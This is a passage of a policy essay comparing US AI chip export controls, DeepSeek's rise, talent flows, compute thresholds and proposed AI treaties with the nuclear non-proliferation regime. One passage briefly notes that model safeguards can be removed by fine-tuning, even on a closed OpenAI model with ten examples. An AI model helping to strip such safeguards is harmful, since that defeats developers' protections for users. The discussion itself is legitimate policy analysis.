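The rule most resembled the NPT in its limits on how the middle group could use its chips. Approved data centres there could run AI models for customers but could not train the most advanced closed models without American permission. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described part of the aim as "keeping frontier training at home". Middle-group countries would have been in much the same position as non-nuclear states, which may run reactors but not build bombs.

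BIS also restricted exports of these models' trained weights. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model no more capable than the best open one. Any company, including a Chinese one, could therefore loosen this part of the rule by publishing a more capable open model.

### What Poland could have bought

BIS set the caps in units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

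1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP

Each middle-group country had an allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, so Poland could have imported

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 50,000 H100s

over three years. OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of 1.7 million by the end of 2025. Newer chips would have used up the allowance faster. It would have covered only about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200, the H100's successor.

There were several ways around the 50,000, however.

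| Route into Poland | Limit in the rule | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP for the country | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences, after an agreement with Washington | Up to twice as much | 100,000 |
| A company approved for Poland | 5,064 million TPP per company by 2027 | 320,000 |
| An approved company from a favoured country or the United States | 7 percent of its worldwide AI compute | 350,000 for a company with 5 million |

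Only the two routes through ordinary licences counted towards the national cap. The last row is based on a company about the size of Google. Google could have put seven times Poland's basic allowance into a single Polish data centre without using any of that allowance. An American company also had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States, and no approved company could put more than a quarter of its AI compute outside the United States and the favoured group.

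The cap was therefore much less strict than "50,000 chips" sounds, if Poland was willing to rely on companies that Washington had vetted. Companies outside the favoured group could get their own allowance only if their government had an arrangement with the United States. Winter-Levy (2025), in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*, gives G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, as an example of a firm that might seek one.

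### Objections and withdrawal

The European Commission protested on the day of the announcement. The *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". According to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), members of the Parliament objected that the EU is supposed to be a single market, but a company in Germany could now buy chips freely while one across the border in Czechia could not. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reports fears that the caps would derail plans to train models on European public supercomputers.

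Euratom's members had faced a similar division over nuclear inspections, but they could negotiate a common answer because the Soviet Union badly wanted West Germany to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States could issue the Diffusion Rule without any other country's agreement.

American companies also objected. Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach", and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to eeNews Europe's *Europe joins protests against Biden's AI chip sales restrictions*. Brookings argued that Washington would create artificial scarcity in the middle group and let a few American cloud companies ration the supply. The Diplomat expected the rule to backfire. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wanted to keep the groups but treat India, Israel and Poland better.

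On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. This let other countries buy more American chips, but the administration still wanted to keep them from buying Chinese ones. On the same day, it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

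The replacement took 18 months. BIS sent a draft for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). One version under discussion would have simplified the process for orders of up to about 1,000 chips and tied very large purchases to investment in the United States (Tom's Hardware, *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*).

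### Selling to China again

In 2025 the Trump administration began allowing chip exports to China in return for a share of the revenue. In April it had stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules. That summer it reversed the decision in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200, for a 25 percent share.

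BIS put this into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. Baker McKenzie explains that BIS used to presume it would refuse such sales and now decides case by case. The seller must show that American customers have enough supply, and a laboratory in the United States must test the chips' performance. The buyer must have adequate security and safeguards against remote use by others. These conditions protect American supply and keep the chips with the approved buyer, but they don't limit how capable a model the buyer may train.

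In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on listed firms to their majority-owned affiliates, which stopped those firms from buying through such subsidiaries. Six weeks later it suspended the extension until 9 November 2026 as part of a trade deal with China, according to International Trade Insights. China also had leverage as a supplier, and it suspended new controls on its exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

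Governments also bargained over nuclear exports, but the London guidelines stayed in place while individual governments made exceptions. The United States writes the chip export rules and has opened the rules themselves to negotiation.

### The rule of November 2026

Later tightening dealt mainly with chips outside China. Chinese companies had been renting computing power in Southeast Asia, which let them use hardware they could not import. In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that a Chinese-owned company needs a licence wherever it operates (Quartz, 2026). The guidance covered Chinese subsidiaries that buy chips but did not stop a Malaysian company from buying chips and renting them to a Chinese one.

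On 16 November, BIS issued a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips, described in the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence to send these chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in arms-embargoed countries. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 760 H100s. Operators can't avoid it by dividing a customer's work among linked sites, and those already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence. Systems for recommending products or social media posts are exempt.

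The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials consider these countries more likely than most to pass the chips on to China. American-owned data centres there are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. BIS restored its older licence requirements for the Gulf states and several other groups of countries, and deleted most of the Diffusion Rule, including the caps and the controls on model weights. Chips going to Poland, Switzerland and India therefore no longer need a licence simply because of their destination.

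The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the dispute over chips unresolved. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and told the Commerce Department to release it, which suggests that the White House had lost patience with Commerce.

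### The Gulf deals and Pax Silica

The Gulf states benefited from the Diffusion Rule's withdrawal. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended in April 2025 that the United States keep cap-like limits on the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia even if it dropped them elsewhere, because these two could overtake the United States in AI (CNAS (2025)). Trump visited both countries the next month and announced large AI deals instead. The Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as big as those they built at home. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. A GB300 is more than twice as powerful as an H100, so each company's allowance exceeded the basic cap the rule would have set for its whole country.

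The administration has also formed a group of countries to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration, called Pax Silica, in December 2025, according to a hostile account in Socialist Voice's *Pax Silica* (2026). Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. By June the group had 24 members, and 35 countries had endorsed a joint statement on AI, according to *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026). In November the United States and nine partners agreed to set up five working groups on protecting sensitive technology, but Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* reports that they imposed no immediate trade restrictions.

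Pax Silica resembles the nuclear suppliers' club, the London group, only in that its members are suppliers. The London group existed to refuse certain sales, whereas Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, emphasises joint projects and says there is "no ceiling to technology". India, Israel and the Emirates, which were all outside the favoured 18 in 2025, are now members of Pax Silica. Singapore is on the list of five countries whose companies need licences, even though it was a founding member.

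### How much gets through

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, though the range is wide. The median is 13 times what the Diffusion Rule would have let Poland import on ordinary licences over three years.

The Megaspeed case shows how difficult it is to tell smuggling from ordinary trade. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that American investigators have been examining the company since 2024 as part of an inquiry into foreign firms suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that an executive helped arrange $12 billion of deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. After two years, the authorities have not publicly established where the chips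 went. A buyer in Singapore can have a real data centre, real customers and a legal reason to own thousands of chips, much as the parts Abdul Qadeer Khan's agents bought had ordinary uses.

Renting chips legally may have mattered as much as smuggling them. The Korea Times reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies while the Commerce Department delayed replacing the Diffusion Rule.

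### Compared with the nuclear suppliers' club

The United States wrote the chip rules by itself and told its allies which group they were in, whereas both sides in the Cold War backed the London guidelines. The controls on chipmaking equipment are much more like the London club, because the Netherlands and Japan write their own lists and Washington had to persuade them.

Unilateral rules are quicker to make and easier to undo. France delayed full-scope safeguards for more than a decade, while BIS put its November rule into force three days after publishing it. The caps that middle-group countries planned around in January 2025 disappeared in May, and Malaysia could buy chips without a licence in October 2026 but not in December. Other governments have little reason to make lasting concessions for access that the current or next US administration may withdraw.

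Countries buying nuclear technology also had clearer terms. If they accepted inspection, they could expect to be able to buy most civilian equipment. The Diffusion Rule offered approved companies more chips in return for security measures, and offered governments a larger quota if they aligned their export controls with Washington's. But a country could not join the favoured group by meeting a published standard, and China would have stayed embargoed whatever it promised. The United States accepted no limit on its own AI, not even one as vague as the disarmament commitment in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

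The two differ most on inspection. The Diffusion Rule outlined safeguards for approved companies, which would have reported their chips by type and location twice a year, kept records for five years and opened their sites to American reviewers. Companies also had to explain how they would prove that their chips had not moved, for example by timing signals to nearby servers. The reviewers would have worked for the government whose companies were selling the chips, whereas IAEA inspectors work for an international agency to which buyers also belong. Counting chips also does not reveal anything about the models trained on them. BIS dropped this outline with the rest of the rule and now relies mainly on exporters and data centres to investigate their own customers.

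### Did the controls slow China down?

The argument that the controls have held China back is that it lags far behind in AI compute because it lacks what the controls deny it. Huawei lacks advanced memory, which the United States barred from sale to China in December 2024, and its manufacturers lack the Dutch extreme-ultraviolet machines. Without the controls, Chinese companies would presumably have bought Nvidia's chips, like other companies that could afford them.

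Critics argue that the controls gave Huawei a protected market. Before 2022, Chinese developers had little reason to choose slower domestic chips with unfamiliar software. Once American supply became unreliable, they had to buy them, and that revenue now funds Huawei's next designs. Huawei's rise past Nvidia inside China in 2025 fits this account. If the critics are right, the controls give the United States a few years' advantage and then leave it with a Chinese competitor and no leverage.

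Both effects are probably real, but the evidence for the first is stronger. China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022 and set up a national investment fund in 2014, so the controls don't explain all of its progress. Huawei also leads inside China partly because Nvidia has been absent, and Epoch AI's forecasts give little reason to expect Huawei to match Nvidia's output soon. The second effect would take longer to appear, though, because a chip industry needs a decade or more to mature.

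American policy has followed both theories. Selling H200s to China makes sense as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware, and the November rule as a way to deny them computing power. Because both policies are in force at once, neither theory is being tested on its own.

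## Talent and know-how: DeepSeek and where AI researchers work

Even when export controls block chip shipments, engineers can still learn to do more with the chips they have. The best-known example is DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and that came close to the best American model of that kind. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors questioned whether good AI needed so many chips.

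If DeepSeek caught up using few chips and researchers trained in China, neither chip controls nor a lead in talent will keep frontier AI rare for long. DeepSeek was much stronger in talent than in chips.

### The $5.6 million model

The number that alarmed investors comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model it turned into R1. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, one of the versions Nvidia made for China. The run took about 2.79 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at a rent of $2 an hour:

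2,788,000 × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

In *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers later put the extra training that produced R1 at $294,000, on 512 H800s.

These figures are plausible, but they cover only the final training runs. DeepSeek states in its report that the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the price of the chips. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips before the controls began in October 2022. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, and that it and High-Flyer had spent well over a billion dollars on them. American officials have alleged that some of these were chips DeepSeek was not allowed to buy, which Nvidia disputes.

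DeepSeek was therefore an efficient company with a lot of American hardware, and its early success is little evidence of what a company could do without any. Liang said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

### Who built it

Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution looked up the past affiliations of the more than 200 people who wrote five DeepSeek papers published between January 2024 and February 2025. They used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, and found usable records for 201 people. Of these, 111 had studied and worked only in China, and 49 had spent time at an American institution, often for only a year.

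The method relies on OpenAlex, which records where people were when they published, so it misses jobs that produced no papers and can confuse researchers who share a common Chinese name. DeepSeek's longer author lists also include people who labelled data or handled legal compliance. Still, these errors would have to be very large to overturn the finding that most of the team trained in China.

A lead in talent did not protect the American position. The 111 researchers never needed a US visa, so refusing them one would not have affected what they learned.

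### How far behind are Chinese models now?

The most careful public measurement comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro that April and put it about eight months behind the best American models on public release. CAISI used a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task together, on the assumption that the model solves the task with probability

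*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

On DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. The choice of tests explains the difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, V4 Pro got 90 percent and GPT-5.5 got 96. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro got 44 percent and GPT-5.5 got 78. CAISI works for a government that is competing with China, but it chose its tests before it saw the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond to check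 that it was running the model properly.

DeepSeek also has strong Chinese competitors. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the gap between American and Chinese AI might have collapsed. A week later, American and British government testers measured the gap in cyber capabilities. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In a test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

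DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found that it scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a general test, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. The gap had narrowed to 3 percent from 15 percent early in the year. But only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese, and models that differ little on a test where all the models score above 80 can differ much more on harder work. In the newest comparison, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported in December that Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched an American model's level within 93 days on one index, but trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on another.

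Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months. A reasonable estimate for 2026 is four to eight months on ordinary tasks and longer in specialised areas such as cyber attack. These comparisons leave out models that American companies have built but not released, so the actual lag is probably longer.

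### How much of it came from the United States?

A negotiator can't tell from a lag in months what would happen if the leader stopped. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a LessWrong essay by tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, people and data, and a part derived from the United States. The derived part includes smuggled chips, researchers who return from American laboratories, espionage, and distillation (training a model on a better model's answers). OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025.

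If American companies agreed to pause, Chinese developers would slow down too if they depend mostly on distillation, because they would soon have nothing better to copy. If their progress is mostly homegrown, they would instead catch up in about as many months as they are behind. The seven-month lag is consistent with either outcome. Tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves the most attention, because it may matter a great deal and is relatively easy to reduce.

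Epoch AI calculates that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of AI compute in China. The share of DeepSeek's know-how that came from American models is unknown, and American companies have an interest in estimating it high.

### Open weights

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reports that V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters (individual weights) and an MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify it, including for profit. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 552 gigabytes, so it could just fit on a single server with eight H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Thousands of companies and universities own a server like that, but very few could have trained the model.

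A government that downloads DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash has the finished model the same day, and neither DeepSeek nor Beijing can take it back. No nuclear transfer worked this way. Even with China's help, Pakistan needed years to enrich enough uranium for a bomb.

The best open-weight models are taking less time to catch up with the best closed ones. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. A closed model that only two or three American companies can offer in the spring may therefore have a free equivalent by the autumn.

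That is good news for many governments. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a count of only 39 countries that host public cloud centres, 30 of them with AI chips. Other countries can adapt a published model or send their data abroad. Gomes argues that restricting open weights would push users towards unsupervised channels and make poorer countries more dependent on foreign clouds. He also concedes that anyone who holds the weights can remove a model's safeguards. Researchers have done the same to one of OpenAI's closed models with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. OpenAI can shut down an account that does this, but the developer of an open model has no such control over copies on other people's servers.

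Both governments have started to act on this. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes an October proposal from China's Ministry of Commerce to require companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. Open-source releases would get approval automatically, so little would change at first, but Beijing would have a procedure it could tighten later. In the same month, the US Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek and its models from federal civilian procurement. The American order covers only that procurement, while the Chinese rule, if strictly enforced, would affect nearly everyone who uses the best open models.

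### Where leading researchers trained and work

Any ranking of countries by AI talent depends on whom it counts. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, counted researchers with papers at NeurIPS, the field's best-known conference, and treated them as roughly the top fifth of AI researchers. It defined their origin as the country where they took their first degree. In 2022, 47 percent came from China, 18 percent from the United States and 5 percent from India. China's share had been 29 percent in 2019. The United States was still where the most researchers worked, but its share had fallen from 59 to 42 percent over those three years, while China's had risen from 11 to 28 percent.

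The result changes under a stricter definition. Among researchers whose papers the conference chose for talks, about the top 2 percent, 57 percent worked in the United States and only 12 percent in China. Both measures also leave out people at companies that have stopped publishing, which now include most American frontier developers.

The newest figures, from Stanford HAI, use a much broader definition. They come from a dataset by the firm Zeki that counts anyone with visible AI output, such as research papers, published data or new models. The dataset leaves out China, which is a serious gap. The table shows these counts beside the number of notable models that Epoch AI lists for each place. The European row is the total for the ten European countries in the data. The movement figures are twelve-month averages of arrivals minus departures.

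| | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Net movement, 2025 | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | +26.0 | 50 |
| Ten European countries | About 165,000 | +4.3 | 2 |
| India | 50,460 | −16.9 | None listed |
| Canada | 31,450 | −7.1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 5,960 | −1.8 | 5 |
| China | Not covered | Not covered | 30 |

Europe has three-quarters as many of these researchers as the United States but produced one twenty-fifth as many notable models. South Korea, with fewer of them than the Netherlands, produced more notable models than Europe. The number of researchers is evidently a very poor guide to who can build a leading model. Money, chips and the number of Europeans who work for American companies must explain much of the difference.

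The American lead in attracting AI researchers and developers is shrinking quickly. Net movement to the United States fell from an average of 324.6 at its peak in 2022 to 26 in 2025. The number who moved there has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year. India had the largest net loss in the data. Germany had a small net loss, and Britain had a small net gain.

Chinese AI researchers who already work in the United States mostly stay. The Carnegie Endowment found that of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. So China's growing share of AI researchers comes more from students who never leave China than from researchers who return, which fits what Zegart and Johnston found at DeepSeek.

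Recent policies probably reinforce this. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively" revoke the visas of some Chinese students, although President Trump later said he would welcome 600,000 of them. That September he imposed a $100,000 charge on new applications for H-1B visas, the main route for skilled workers, about 70 percent of which go to Indians. China introduced a visa in October 2025 for young foreign science graduates that needs no job offer, and the European Union set aside €500 million to attract researchers. There are also reports that Beijing has told leading AI specialists to avoid travelling to the United States and that DeepSeek has held some employees' passports. Arrivals in the United States had already been falling for years, but these measures may explain part of the steep drop in the last year of the data.

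The United States has driven away skilled people before. In 1955 it deported Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology whom it suspected of communist sympathies, and he later led China's missile programme.

### Horowitz and Kahn's case against the nuclear framework

In their AI Frontiers commentary, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, reject non-proliferation as a model for AI. They doubt that chips can serve as the equivalent of fissile material. They also point out that anyone can copy technical knowledge indefinitely, and that companies want to sell trained models, which are software, as widely as they can. Adding compute may also stop producing better models, which would make chips less important.

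They also argue that the two technologies differ in strategic value. With nuclear weapons, they write, "you either have them or you don't", and even a crude bomb changes how other states treat its owner. AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, because a better version is worth more but a slightly worse one is still useful. If a free model that is a few months old can do most business and military jobs, governments have less reason to collect controlled chips. Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on standards bodies, such as the organisation that sets rules for civil aviation.

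Knowledge alone doesn't separate AI from nuclear weapons as much as Horowitz and Kahn suggest. Bomb know-how also spread, through Abdul Qadeer Khan's network, but Libya still could not make the fissile material it needed to use it. Training a frontier model also takes a scarce resource, computing power. But Horowitz and Kahn are right that running someone else's model takes one server.

Horowitz and Kahn's argument about strategic value is true on average but weaker for particular dangers. Kimi K3 was not far behind American models in general use, but it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the American models achieved about half the time. A government worried about attacks on its power grid cares whether a model can do that. The size of a nuclear arsenal also matters, not just having one, or China would not be enlarging its own. Horowitz and Kahn make an exception for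 a future superintelligence, which might give its creator a lasting advantage. Many supporters of an AI treaty want one because of that possibility.

If they are right about gradual value, though, a treaty on AI would be difficult to draft. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could define its nuclear-weapon states by a test explosion, but no such event marks the arrival of a dangerous AI model, so governments have to choose a numerical threshold.

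### Does scarce hardware still decide who leads?

The reply to Horowitz and Kahn is that good engineers without enough chips have so far never taken the lead. Epoch AI finds that American developers built every model that has led its capability index since 2023. These developers buy far more compute than their competitors. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Chinese developers may find it hard to close the gap using revenue, because China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

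DeepSeek's recent choices support the same view. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that DeepSeek has good models but cannot buy the compute it needs, while Huawei has chips but no leading laboratory to show how well they work. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. TechNode reported in December 2026 that DeepSeek had published the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's chips (*DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*). However, running a finished model is easier than training one, and Huawei's total chip output is small.

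The strongest evidence on the other side is that much higher American spending seems to have produced only a small lead. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a 2.7 percent difference between the best American and Chinese models, despite a 23-fold difference in private investment. The comparison makes China look somewhat better than it should, since private investment leaves out state funding and the 2.7 percent comes from a public leaderboard. But even on CAISI's harder tests, the American lead is about eight months.

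So scarce hardware still largely determines who gets somewhere first. It has much less effect on how long the others take to follow.

### How fast a compute threshold loses its meaning

Developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing power. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024, from over 200 evaluations of language models, that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

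DeepSeek allows a rough check. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each parameter in use and each token, or piece of a word, in the training data. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is a sixth of Belfield's estimate for GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier and which V3 outperformed. A sixfold drop in 21 months means halving about every eight months, and since V3 was the better model, the drop for equal performance was faster.

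More recently, a smaller model overtook a bigger one. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4 Pro, which uses 49 billion parameters at a time, and V4 Flash, which uses 13 billion, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026). *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that by the end of July, further training alone had raised V4 Flash from 40 to 50 points on the firm's index, past V4 Pro's 44. Parameter counts don't measure training compute, so this example doesn't give a rate, but it shows that a model can become much more capable after any check at its release.

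Now take a rule like the European Union's, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Suppose 10²⁵ is exactly what a dangerous ability requires on the day the rule takes effect. After *t* months, the same ability requires

10²⁵ × 2^(−*t*/8) FLOP

At the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 3,500 chips for 100 days and cost $17 million at its assumed rent. If the cost of hardware also falls by 30 percent a year, a trend that *The Open-Weight Paradox* takes from an earlier Stanford report, the requirements shrink like this:

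| Months after the rule | Training compute needed | Chips for a 100-day run | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3,500 | $17 million |
| 12 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,250 | $4.2 million |
| 24 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 440 | $1.0 million |
| 36 | 0.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 160 | $260,000 |

The chip column leaves out any improvement in the chips themselves. Even so, after about 18 months the run would need fewer than 760 H100s, the number at which the American rule of November 2026 begins to restrict chip rentals by Chinese companies. The estimate depends heavily on the pace of progress, since the compute needed would fall tenfold in 17 months at the fast end of Epoch AI's range and in nearly four years at the slow end.

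A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that nobody is worried about, because ordinary training runs keep growing. A regulator could raise the threshold as the frontier advances, but it would then miss cheaper copies of last year's dangerous model. Lowering the threshold would cover those copies, but the regulator would have to inspect hundreds of companies instead of five or ten, in many more countries.

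Whoever drafts an AI agreement will therefore need a way to change the number every year or two without reopening the text. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor guide here. It is very hard to amend, but that has done little harm to its definitions, because the amount of plutonium in a bomb does not change that quickly.

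## Proposed AI agreements and the states each would require

An AI agreement would need a way to update its thresholds, and rules for choosing which states must join before it takes effect and which states run it. The NPT needed only its three depositary governments and any forty other states to join before it took effect. The rules of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 give particular states more weight.

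### How the IAEA and the test-ban treaty choose their states

The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors approves inspection agreements and decides whether to report a state to the UN Security Council. Under Article VI of the agency's statute, the outgoing Board picks the ten member states most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of uranium and other raw materials. The statute also divides the world into eight regions, and any region without a state in the top ten gets a seat for its most advanced member. In practice these two steps fill 13 seats. The agency's full membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms, with a quota for each region.

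This keeps capable states on the Board even if they reject other parts of the nuclear system. India has held a technology seat for decades without joining the NPT. The ranking also leaves room for politics, because the statute doesn't define "most advanced". In 1977 the Board gave Africa's seat to Egypt instead of South Africa, which had a much larger nuclear industry but was isolated over apartheid. No member has a veto, and the Board decides most questions by simple majority, so it could find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations in June 2025 even though China and Russia voted against.

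The test-ban treaty gives a veto to 44 states, because it can't take effect until all of them have ratified it. They are the states that took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and had a power or research reactor on the IAEA's lists. Thirty-five have ratified. The missing nine are:

- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States, which signed but never ratified
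- Russia, which ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023
- India, North Korea and Pakistan, which never signed

India announced in June 1996 that it would not sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The drafters still kept it on the list of states that must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force, which gave India a veto. They did so because Britain, China and Russia did not want a ban that left India, Pakistan and Israel free to test. India then blocked the text in Geneva, and Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it that September. Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force, although more than 170 countries have ratified it. Its monitoring network is operating and detected all six North Korean tests.

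### Agreements built on American allies

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would control large exports of the most advanced AI chips. A new International AI Agency would set safety standards for frontier AI, check that countries followed them, and help spread the benefits. Members would sell advanced chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant, which would give other countries a reason to meet the standards.

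Only five governments would have to take part at the start: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which control the scarce steps in chipmaking. Belfield thinks the threat of cutting off a developer's chip supply would be effective because chips are hard to stockpile. Enriched uranium keeps indefinitely, but a developer that can't replace its chips soon falls behind. He would begin with a registry of chip sales, which could work with reports from just six companies. Audits and tracking features on the chips would come later, and inspections of data centres last. The IAEA took 13 years to agree on its own inspection model.

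China would probably not be a member. Belfield cites its general rivalry with the United States, its objections to the chip export controls, and fears that its inspectors would spy. He points out that his agreement would treat China better than the controls in force when he wrote in 2024, because China could gain access to chips by giving verifiable assurances. Belfield expected those controls to last for the foreseeable future, but Washington has since agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chips in return for a share of the revenue, so China now has less reason to accept inspections in exchange for chips.

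In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, starts from a similar coalition but would offer more to other countries. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and stop non-members from undercutting them. They would deny non-members chips, large amounts of cloud computing, and the weights of dangerous models. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, since they contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. Most other countries could join if they accepted the terms, and a member that broke them could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

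To encourage countries to join, Chips for Peace proposes a choice of benefits, which might include subsidised use of frontier models, computing capacity to run them, training for local experts, or cash. O'Keefe wants the recipient countries to lead the design of these benefits, because many governments in the Global South think the IAEA's aid programmes have fallen short. He also warns that a country could accept chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. North Korea joined the NPT when it wanted Soviet reactors and later left with a weapons programme. Access to a model over the internet is safer to offer because the supplier can end it, but that also makes it worth less to the recipient.

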